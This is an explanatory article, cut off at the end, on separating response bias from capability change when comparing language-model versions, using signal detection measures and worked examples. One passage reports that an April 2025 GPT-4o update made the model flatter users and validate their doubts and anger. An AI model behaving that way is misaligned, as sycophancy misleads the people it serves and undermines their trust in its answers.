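# Separating response bias from capability change when comparing model versions

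## Two reasons a yes/no score can fall

In the summer of 2023, headlines reported that the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a test of prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* took these figures from a study by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. The test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the correct answer was always yes.

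A model's score on yes/no questions can drop from one release to the next because the model has become worse at telling the cases apart. It can also drop because the model now answers no when unsure, where it used to answer yes. A test on which yes is always right cannot separate these explanations. For example, if a test asks whether numbers are prime and all of them are, a model that always answers yes gets full marks and one that always answers no gets zero, even if neither can recognize a prime.

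Psychologists have long faced this problem with human observers, because some report a faint signal at the slightest hint and others only when they are certain. They addressed it with signal detection theory, which measures how well an observer distinguishes signal from noise separately from how readily the observer reports a signal. The same method works for language models if the test includes both questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, and the tester counts the results for each group separately.

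### What a model version is

A large language model computes a likely continuation of the text it receives, using billions of numerical weights set during training. A version is one fixed release of the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that each Claude model ID refers to a single set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and that any update ships under a new ID.

Some names are instead pointers, which the developer can redirect to a newer model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed "chat-latest" at a new model on 5 May 2026, and again on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Anyone who ran a test under that name in early May and repeated it in December compared two different models.

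A model's behaviour can change even when its name and weights stay the same, because users reach it through other software. Anthropic warns that updates to components such as safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally alter a model's observable behaviour slightly. Providers can also change a model's settings. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Release Notes* that the cut to the "Extended" setting was unintentional, and reversed that cut on 4 February.

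Some variation is just chance. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave three models the same prompts twice, days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated their earlier answers 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. Huang used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, as many applications do, so a few changed answers don't prove that the model changed.

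### How training sets a default answer

Developers build a model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, as Anthropic's *Glossary* explains. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals are used to score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

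Pretraining the largest models takes months. Post-training costs far less, so developers repeat it often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training.

Each round of training can shift a model's default answer. When a question gives the model little to go on, it must still answer "yes" or "no", and its training has left it leaning toward one of them. If most of the training examples for some type of question end in "no", the model can learn that proportion along with whatever else the examples teach. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that something like this had happened to GPT-4.

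A change in rewards can also make a model say no more often. Suppose a model puts the probability that the answer is yes at *p*, and a correct answer earns one point. If wrong answers earn nothing, the model does best to say yes whenever *p* is above one half. Now suppose the developer decides that a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no, and deducts a point for it. Saying yes then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, while saying no earns 1 − *p*, so yes is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. When *p* is between one half and two thirds, the best answer has switched from yes to no, although the model's estimate of *p* hasn't changed.

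Real reward signals are more complicated than this, and developers do not always foresee their combined effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Its early assessment was that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting such agreement. OpenAI was describing tone and deference, not scores on yes/no tests, but the episode shows that changing the mix of rewards can shift a model's general tendencies.

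Moral dilemmas provide more direct evidence. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned toward "no", so their advice flipped with the wording of the question. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning (further training on additional data, the usual method of post-training) and concluded that the bias probably arises during fine-tuning.

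*RBCorr* (2026), a study of a method for correcting such biases, also found a moderate lean toward "no" on yes/no datasets. Across its datasets, however, the instruction-tuned models generally spread their answers more evenly than the base models did. Chat training might make a model less likely to endorse actions while evening out its answers to ordinary benchmark questions, but neither study tested this.

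The wording of the options also affects the answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun asked five models questions with neutral options labelled A and B, then repeated them as yes/no questions. In English, switching to yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

Newer models do not all lean the same way, so testers cannot apply a standard correction. Huang asked ten recent models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, and scored the answers on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, scored −0.91. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, scored +0.07 and +0.12 in two reasoning settings and had the strongest pull toward the word "yes" of any model in the study. The scores did not follow release date or model size.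 *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports strong leanings toward yes in some current models and toward no in others. Testers therefore have to measure the default leaning for each version and each type of question.

### Capability and behaviour

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes a model's capability, which is what it can do under some prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does under the prompt it is given. One of the essay's examples comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which GPT-4's programming score fell between March and June. The test counted an answer as a success only if it ran exactly as written, and the June version had begun to add explanatory text around its code. The score could therefore fall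 even if the code was as good as before.

Post-training can change how well a model's answers separate one kind of case from another. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that an updated model should keep most of its capabilities while its behaviour varies, because capabilities come from pretraining, which developers do not repeat. That is a reasonable first guess about a sudden drop, but it does not always hold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six small open models before and after post-training on judging whether a German text came from a person or an AI. With identical prompts, the post-trained model separated the texts less well in 14 of 18 comparisons. On a different task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, post-training greatly improved several models that had done badly. A uniform lean toward one answer cannot explain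 either result, because it does not change how the model ranks the cases.

A lower score after an update could therefore have either cause, and the immediate damage to someone who depends on the model may be much the same. If a bank uses a model to check whether each payment looks fraudulent, and the new version answers yes for fewer of the fraudulent ones, the bank loses money whatever the reason. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people learn how to word their requests to get what they want, and must start again when the model changes. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that a sudden change in a model's responses can break the programs that process them.

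The right fix depends on why the score fell. If a bank's fraud model only answers yes less readily than before, the bank may be able to recover the old performance by rewording the prompt, or by asking for a probability and acting on lower values than before. If the model has become worse at telling fraud from ordinary spending, these changes won't restore it, because catching as much fraud as before would mean stopping more honest customers. The bank would then do better to keep the old version, if the developer still offers it, or look for another model.

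### Hits and false alarms

To tell these situations apart, a tester needs to know how the model answers both yes items, whose correct answer is yes, and no items, whose correct answer is no. The base rate, π, is the share of yes items in the test. Each answer falls into one of four cells, depending on the type of item and whether the model answered yes or no.

| | Yes item | No item |
|---|---|---|
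| Model says yes | Hit | False alarm |
| Model says no | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of yes items. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of no items. Each rate uses only one column of the table. The bottom row does not need separate reporting, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

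Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. A hit rate of 95% is excellent if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but worthless if the false-alarm rate is also 95%, because the model then says yes equally often whether or not yes is correct. The prime-number test had a base rate of 1, meaning every number in it was prime, so it could measure GPT-4's hit rate but not its false-alarm rate, and a diagnosis requires both.

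"Yes" and "no" can stand for any two options. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same counts to models that must decide whether to act. The model scores a hit if it acts when it should, and a false alarm if it acts when it shouldn't.

### A worked example

A hypothetical test has 400 questions, each asking whether a statement follows from a short passage. The correct answer is yes for 200 of them and no for the other 200, so π is 0.5. A developer runs the test on an old and a new version of its model, with the same prompt and settings. The old version answers yes on 160 of the yes items and 60 of the no items. The new version answers yes on 130 of the yes items and 32 of the no items.

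| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 200 yes items) | 160 | 130 |
| False alarms (of 200 no items) | 60 | 32 |
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Correct answers (of 400) | 300 | 298 |
| Accuracy, all items | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy, yes items only | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy, no items only | 70% | 84% |

The old version answered 300 questions correctly, with 160 hits and 140 correct rejections of no items. The new version answered 298 correctly, with 130 hits and 168 correct rejections. Overall accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.5%, a difference of only two questions.

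If the developer had tested only the yes items, it would have seen accuracy fall from 80% to 65% and might well have held back the release. If it had tested only the no items, with the same models giving the same answers, it would have seen accuracy rise from 70% to 84% and perhaps announced an improvement.

The new version answers yes less often than the old one, 162 times out of 400 compared with 220. It is harder to tell from the table whether anything else has changed. The new version has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as would a model that was just as skilled but required stronger evidence before answering yes. But a model that had become more cautious and also slightly worse or slightly better at the task could produce a similar pattern.

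When a model becomes stricter, the ratio of lost hits to avoided false alarms depends on how strict it was to begin with, so the 30 lost hits and 28 avoided false alarms can't simply be subtracted and treated as a small net loss. Interpreting them requires a statistical model of the evidence behind the answers. Signal detection theory provides one, which is used to convert H and F into a sensitivity, d′, and a criterion, c.

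## Measuring discrimination and the tendency to say yes separately

### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that every question gives the observer some amount of evidence for yes, and that the observer answers yes when this amount reaches a threshold. Sometimes the researcher can see the evidence directly. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in any child who scores 10 or higher on a behaviour checklist. The checklist score is the evidence and 10 is the threshold. In most studies, the researcher sees only the observer's answers and has to infer the evidence and the threshold from them.

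Children with ADHD score higher on average, but some of them may score 8, and some children without it may score 12. Because the two groups' scores overlap, any threshold produces some errors. Raising the threshold to 13 would spare some healthy children a false diagnosis, but the psychologist would also miss more children with the disorder.

The hit rate H is the share of the yes-item distribution above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the no-item distribution above it. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. H can rise while F falls only if the two distributions overlap less.

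The idea that errors are a sign of noisy evidence goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 analysed how people judge which of two weights is heavier. According to Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), statisticians and psychologists developed the modern theory in the early 1950s, and Tanner and Swets applied it to yes/no tasks in 1954. The standard texts are Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) and Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory: A User's Guide*, now in its third edition.

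The theory soon proved useful outside the laboratory. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in response bias rather than failing attention, and remedies for that change would not work if the inspectors had become worse at spotting faults.

### Computing d′ and c

The simplest version of the theory assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation. Let that standard deviation be one unit of evidence, and let the average evidence for no items be 0. The average for yes items is then d′, the distance between the two averages. Let *t* be the threshold.

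The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If a share *p* of the area under the curve lies below a point, z(*p*) is that point's distance from the centre in standard deviations. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets provide it as NORM.S.INV.

F is the share of the no-item curve above *t*. Because the curve is symmetrical, z(F) = −*t*. The yes-item curve has the same shape but is centred on d′, so z(H) = d′ − *t*. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the threshold:

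d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves, which is at d′/2:

c = *t* − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c = 0, the observer misses yes items as often as it raises false alarms on no items. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means it says yes readily.

We can apply these formulas to the hypothetical developer's two models, the newer of which had 30 fewer hits and 28 fewer false alarms than the old one. We calculated the results below from unrounded values.

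| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| z(F) | −0.52 | −0.99 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Criterion, c | −0.16 | +0.30 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, while the criterion rose by 0.46. This suggests that the new version distinguishes the two kinds of item about as well as the old one but needs more evidence before it answers yes. If the old version had kept its d′ and raised its threshold until it answered yes to only 16% of no items, it would have scored about 129 hits. The new version scored 130, so the drop in hits is almost exactly what we would expect from the lower false-alarm rate, although 400 answers are too few to rule out a modest change in sensitivity.

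Suppose instead the new version had produced 130 hits but still 60 false alarms. Its accuracy on yes items would be the same 65%, but d′ would have dropped to 0.91 and c would be only +0.07. The developer would then have good reason to suspect a loss of ability.

Overall accuracy can also mislead when a test has equal numbers of yes and no items. Wixted compares two people taking a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so gets 84% of the answers right. The other has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of 2.0, and the second person scores lower only because they are much more willing to say yes.

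### Comparing criteria when sensitivity differs

Since c is measured in standard deviations, the same value can describe different behaviour. With d′ = 2 and c = 0.5, a model says yes to 69% of yes items. With d′ = 0.5 and the same c, it says yes to only 40% of them, because the threshold now lies above the centre of the yes-item curve. Some researchers therefore divide c by d′, which gives 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. In the developer's example, this ratio moves from −0.12 to +0.22. The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is near zero.

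A change in ability can shift the best criterion. If a wrong yes loses a point, as in the earlier reward example, a model scores best by saying yes only when yes is at least twice as likely as no. If yes and no items are equally common, the best threshold is where the yes-item curve is twice as high as the no-item curve. Psychologists call this ratio of heights β, and in the equal-width model its natural logarithm equals c × d′. The best c is therefore ln 2 divided by d′, or 0.51 for a model with a d′ of 1.37. If d′ fell to 0.70, the best c would rise to 0.99. A model that became less skilled under unchanged rewards could therefore become more reluctant to say yes, and a tester who noticed only the reluctance would miss the loss of skill.

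### Noise in a model that always gives the same answer

A person may hear a faint tone on one trial and miss the identical tone on the next, partly because activity in the nervous system fluctuates. A language model with its randomness switched off should give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but the theory still applies because the items differ. In the developer's test, some statements follow obviously from their passages, and others follow only after several steps. Some false statements look plausible because they repeat the passage's wording. The two distributions describe how the evidence varies across these items.

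d′ describes a model's performance on a particular set of items. If the developer replaces easy passages with hard ones, d′ will fall even though the model is the same, so both versions have to answer the same questions. Running the same 400 questions ten times on a deterministic model adds no information, because the answers are identical each time. Turning on randomness makes the answers vary between runs, but it doesn't replace testing more items.

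### The ROC curve and AUC

A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of the threshold an item fell on. A tester can learn more from a graded score, such as a probability the model states or the difference between its internal scores for "yes" and "no". The tester can then apply every possible threshold to the same scores and calculate H and F for each.

Plotting H against F at all these thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Strict thresholds give points near the bottom left, where both rates are low, and lenient ones give points near the top right. A model that cannot tell the items apart stays on the diagonal, where H equals F. Two versions that differ only in their criterion sit at different points on the same curve, while versions that differ in sensitivity have different curves.

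Confidence ratings also work. On a scale from 1 (surely no) to 6 (surely yes), the tester first counts only ratings of 6 as yes, then ratings of 5 and 6, and so on, which gives five points on the curve.

AUC, the area under this curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen yes item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no item. It is 0.5 for a model that is guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a model gives three yes items the probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three no items 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The yes item has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

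Suppose a new version halves every probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the old version answered yes to two yes items and one no item, but the new one answers no to everything. Judged by its answers alone, the new version seems to have lost all ability. AUC is still 0.89, because the order of the items hasn't changed, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores exactly the old answers.

If the equal-width assumption holds, a tester can also estimate AUC from plain yes/no answers using the formula Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The estimates for the developer's two versions are 0.833 and 0.835.

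### Distributions of different widths

Evidence may vary more across yes items than across no items. Suppose it has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for yes items, but still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for no items. A lenient threshold at 0 gives H = 0.84 and F = 0.50, so d′ is 1.0. A strict threshold at 1.5 gives H = 0.50 and F = 0.07, so d′ is 1.5. Changing only the threshold therefore makes the model seem much better.

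A graded score can reveal this problem. If the tester plots z(H) against z(F), normal distributions produce a straight line, known as the z-ROC. Its slope, *s*, is the standard deviation of the no items divided by that of the yes items. A slope of 1 means equal widths, and a slope below 1 means that the yes items vary more. Researchers can then replace d′ with a measure that allows for the difference:

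d_a = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)]

d_a equals the distance between the two centres divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example above, d_a is 1.18 at both thresholds. When *s* is 1, d_a and d′ are the same.

If the slope for both versions were 0.7, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a d_a of 1.40 for the old version and 1.25 for the new one, so what looked like a pure change in criterion would include some loss of sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a single pair of rates is not enough to tell whether the widths are equal. A developer who has only yes/no answers therefore has to treat the conclusion as provisional.

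Unequal widths can also result from how a tester combines data. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, describe an imaginary test in which half the valid arguments are easy, with an average evidence of 3, and half are hard, with an average of 1. Every distribution has a standard deviation of 1. Pooling the easy and hard arguments gives the valid ones an estimated standard deviation of 1.32, so they look more variable than the invalid ones. Many AI benchmarks also mix easy and hard items.

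Pooling can also make sensitivity look lower. In another of their examples, two people each have a d′ of 1. The stricter person has a hit rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, and the more lenient person has rates of 84% and 50%. The average rates, 57% and 28%, give a d′ of only 0.76. The same could happen to a model that is strict about medicine and lenient about history. If a new version's criterion varies more between topics, its pooled d′ can fall even though its sensitivity on each topic is unchanged. Calculating d′ separately for each topic avoids this.

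### Rates of 0 or 1, and d′ below zero

A model that raises no false alarms has F = 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ has no finite value. The most common remedy changes only the extreme rates. For a group of *n* items, it replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n* and a rate of 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*. The log-linear correction may work better, according to Stanislaw and Todorov. The tester adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, adds 1 to the number of yes items and to the number of no items, and then calculates the rates. With 0 false alarms on 200 no items, F becomes 0.5/201, or about 0.0025, and z(F) is −2.81.

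Researchers who favour the log-linear correction recommend applying it to all results, not only the extreme ones, because correcting only one version could create a difference between the two. The correction hardly affects ordinary rates. In the developer's example, it changes d′ from 1.37 to 1.36 for the old version and from 1.38 to 1.37 for the new one.

The corrected value depends on the size of the test. No false alarms on 50 items gives a z(F) of −2.33, compared with −2.81 for 200 items. Wixted argues that frequent rates of 0 or 1 are a sign of a fault in the test, such as too few items or items that are too easy, and that it is better to fix the test than to correct the rates. The correction also cannot replace missing data. If a test has no items whose correct answer is "no", the formula returns F = 0.5/1 = 0.5 regardless of how the model answers.

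A negative d′ means the model says yes more often when the correct answer is no than when it is yes. If the true value is near zero, chance can produce a slightly negative result. A strongly negative d′ usually means the model can tell the items apart but its answers are reversed. For instance, the model may misread a question that contains a negation, or the scoring program may have swapped the labels. A hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 80% give a d′ of −1.68, and swapping the answers would give +1.68. AUC falls below 0.5 in the same cases.

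### Temperature changes more than the criterion

Experimenters can shift a person's threshold for reporting a tone without affecting their hearing. They play the same tones but pay more for hits or charge more for false alarms. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether changing a language model's temperature has a similar effect.

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and picks one with probability proportional to exp(*x*/T), where *x* is the token's score and T is the temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often.

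Cacioli gave 8,000 factual questions, open-ended rather than yes/no, to three small open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, were instruction-tuned, which is a form of post-training. The third was the base version of Llama-3-8B. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise, so sensitivity here meant how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

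Before collecting the data, Cacioli registered the prediction that temperature would move the criterion, c, but change AUC by no more than about 0.016. The criterion moved as predicted, from about −2.88 at the lowest temperature to about −1.40 at the highest. But AUC also rose, by between 0.071 and 0.146, in all six combinations of model and question set.

Cacioli attributes the higher AUC at high temperatures to a wider spread of log-probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate. The models had not become more knowledgeable. On one question set, the base Llama model answered 59.2% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 33.6% at 2.0. In a hearing experiment, changing the rewards does not change the tone, but changing a model's temperature can change its answer, and therefore which trials count as correct and the evidence attached to them.

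Changing the temperature is no better as a way to move the criterion on yes/no questions. Suppose a model scores "yes" two points above "no" on every yes item, and two points below it on every no item. At a temperature of 1, it says yes to 88% of yes items and 12% of no items, so d′ is 2.36. At a temperature of 2, the rates are 73% and 27%, and d′ is 1.23. The criterion is zero in both cases, because the higher temperature makes the answers more random without making the model favour yes or no. A cleaner method is to record the model's scores once and apply different thresholds to them, which cannot change the order of the items.

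Asking a model to be cautious may not change only the criterion either. When Cacioli told the two instruction-tuned models to answer conservatively, they refused 8.0% and 10.6% of the questions. The criterion moved by 0.11 at most, while sensitivity (d_a) fell by 0.11 to 0.25. A developer who rewords the prompt to reverse a change in criterion should therefore measure sensitivity again.

The same study compared Llama with and without instruction tuning. At a temperature of 1.0, the two models differed by 0.48 in c but by only 0.055 in d_a, and Cacioli concluded that the tuning had mainly changed how the model responds. The AUC results support this conclusion less, because the tuned model scored 0.773 and the base model 0.836, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. At a temperature of 0.1, even the d_a values differ widely, at 1.43 and 1.03.

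AUC is safer to use than d_a here because d_a assumes normal distributions. The z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so correct answers varied more in confidence than incorrect ones, and the fitted distributions departed somewhat from normal. The printed formula for d_a also multiplies z(H) by *s*, but under the paper's definition of *s* it should multiply z(F) instead.

A manual check found that the scoring program had marked 30.1% of correct answers as wrong, often because the answer was wordy or used a name missing from the answer list. Cacioli argues that these errors affect every temperature equally, but the answers change with temperature, so the errors may too. The results are good evidence against using temperature to adjust the criterion, but weaker evidence about what post-training does, especially in much larger recent models.

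### Belief bias in human reasoning

Psychologists who study reasoning have debated a similar problem since the 1980s. People are more likely to accept an argument as logically valid if they already believe its conclusion. Many accept, for example, that if all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, then all roses are flowers, even though this true conclusion does not follow from the premises.

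Trippas and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard in which people accepted 92% of valid arguments and 92% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was 0 points for believable conclusions and 38 points for unbelievable ones. Researchers took such differences as evidence that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe.

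Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this interpretation in 2010. Subtracting F from H assumes that a change in bias moves both rates by equal amounts, which would make the ROC a straight line. The ROCs they built from confidence ratings were curved, and the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve. They concluded that believability changes how readily people accept an argument but not their ability to recognize a valid one.

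Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) repeated the experiment in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*. People accepted 83% of valid arguments and 56% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, and 71% and 37% when they were unbelievable. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was larger for unbelievable conclusions (34 points, compared with 27), as in earlier studies. For believable and unbelievable conclusions respectively, these average rates give fairly close d′ values (0.80 and 0.89) but c values that are much further apart (−0.55 and −0.11). Fitting a fuller model to the confidence ratings showed no reliable difference in sensitivity.

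Klauer and Kellen objected that the same pattern could also arise if a believable conclusion made every argument seem stronger, whether valid or invalid, while the person's threshold stayed the same. In the standard model, raising all the evidence by some amount is mathematically identical to lowering the threshold by that amount, so H, F, d′ and c are the same in both cases.

To separate the two explanations, Stephens and colleagues showed one group only believable conclusions and another group only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief merely made all the arguments seem stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the difference in c would disappear. The difference remained, which favours a change in threshold. This test is hard to apply to language models, because a model that gets each question in a fresh conversation cannot adjust to the rest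 of the set. For such a model, a higher c could mean either a higher threshold or weaker evidence for yes on every item, and telling which requires looking inside the model.

Dubé and Kellen, who had been on opposite sides, both co-wrote the 2018 analysis by Trippas and colleagues. It combined 22 studies with 993 participants and allowed for differences between people and between arguments. The estimated d_a was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. The two distributions also appeared about equally wide. When the researchers pooled participants within each study, as earlier work had done, the widths for unbelievable conclusions looked unequal.

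*The SDT model of belief bias*, by Trippas, Handley and Verde, found that believability affected accuracy on complex arguments but not on simple ones. Two model versions with the same d′ across a whole test may likewise differ on the hardest items, so a developer should also compare them on those items separately.

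## How the mix of yes and no items changes the score

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Accuracy combines the share of yes items a model gets right, H, with the share of no items it gets right, 1 − F. Each counts in proportion to how many items of that kind the test contains:

accuracy = πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)

If H changes by ΔH between two versions and F changes by ΔF, accuracy changes by πΔH − (1 − π)ΔF. The model's behaviour determines ΔH and ΔF, but whoever builds the test chooses π.

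In the developer's example, H fell by 0.15 and F by 0.14, while d′ hardly moved. On a test with 90% yes items, accuracy would fall from 79.0% to 66.9%. With 10% yes items, it would rise from 71.0% to 82.1%, so greater reluctance to say yes would look like an 11-point improvement. Accuracy would barely change with 50% yes items, and would not change at all with about 48%.

The mix changes accuracy only for models biased toward yes or no. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind your prevalence!* that accuracy changes linearly with the share of yes items, from 1 − F when there are none to H when there are only yes items. If a model is equally accurate on both kinds, H equals 1 − F and accuracy is the same for every mix.

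A tester who publishes H and F separately lets readers work out the accuracy for their own base rate. Suppose the developer's model checks payments, of which 1% are fraudulent. If each version's H and F carry over to these payments, the new version raises accuracy from 70.1% to 83.8%, but it also misses more of the fraud, 35% instead of 20%.

### The best criterion for a lopsided test

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that maximises accuracy in the equal-width model:

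c* = ln((1 − π)/π) / d′

With equal numbers of yes and no items, the criterion that maximizes accuracy, c*, is 0. With 90% yes items and the old version's d′ of 1.37, c* is −1.60. A model with that criterion says yes to 99% of yes items and 82% of no items, and scores 90.8%. A model that always says yes scores 90%, so skill at the task adds less than one percentage point.

Such a test is therefore very poor at detecting a loss of ability. If d′ fell by about half, from 1.37 to 0.70, and the model again used the best criterion, accuracy would drop only from 90.8% to 90.0%. If d′ stayed at 1.37 but the criterion moved from −1.60 to the neutral value of 0, accuracy would drop to 75.3%.

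Unless the prompt states the base rate, whether a model's default leaning suits a test is largely a matter of luck.

Maniscalco and colleagues account for rewards by adding ln Q to the numerator of the formula. Q is the gain from being right rather than wrong on a no item, divided by the corresponding gain on a yes item. In the earlier example, where a wrong yes lost a point, Q is 2. If two thirds of the items are yes items, the penalty and the base rate cancel, and the best criterion is 0.

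### Precision, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Testers who distrust accuracy often report other measures. Precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, and ranges from −1 to 1. The table gives these measures for the developer's old and new versions, along with balanced accuracy and the lower of the two class accuracies, H and 1 − F.

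| Measure (old → new) | 10% yes items | 50% yes items | 90% yes items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 → 0.821 | 0.750 → 0.745 | 0.790 → 0.669 |
| Precision | 0.229 → 0.311 | 0.727 → 0.802 | 0.960 → 0.973 |
| F1 | 0.356 → 0.421 | 0.762 → 0.718 | 0.873 → 0.779 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.314 → 0.362 | 0.503 → 0.499 | 0.346 → 0.300 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.750 → 0.745 | 0.750 → 0.745 | 0.750 → 0.745 |
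| Lower class accuracy | 0.700 → 0.650 | 0.700 → 0.650 | 0.700 → 0.650 |

In the equal-width model, a stricter criterion always removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the hits. Precision therefore rises whatever the mix of yes and no items, which favours the version that answers yes less readily.

F1 leaves out correct rejections, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy*. With 90% yes items, a model that always says yes has an F1 of 0.947, well above either of the developer's versions. F1 also depends on which answer the tester treats as "positive". On the evenly mixed test, F1 for yes falls from 0.762 to 0.718, but F1 for no, calculated from the same answers, rises from 0.737 to 0.767.

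The Matthews coefficient avoids that last problem. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for medical imaging, notes that swapping the two classes leaves it unchanged. But it still depends on the base rate:

Matthews coefficient = (H − F) × √[π(1 − π) / (P(1 − P))]

Here P is the share of all items to which the model says yes. Guesné and colleagues, who work on models that predict the properties of chemicals, use invented data to show that the coefficient can fall even when both rates improve. Their model has a hit rate of 0.68 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.85 on a test with 60% positive items. When they drop the compounds the model is unsuited to, the rates rise to 0.71 and 0.89, but the coefficient falls from 0.52 to 0.38 because 90% of the remaining items are positive.

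Despite the coefficient's dependence on the base rate, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) recommend it over balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. Chicco and Jurman had argued in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020) that it is high only when a model does well in all four cells of the hits-and-misses table. This property is useful for judging one model on one test. When two versions are scored on the same test, the dependence on the base rate does less harm, but a change in criterion can still move the coefficient, as the last column of the table shows.

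### What balanced accuracy leaves in

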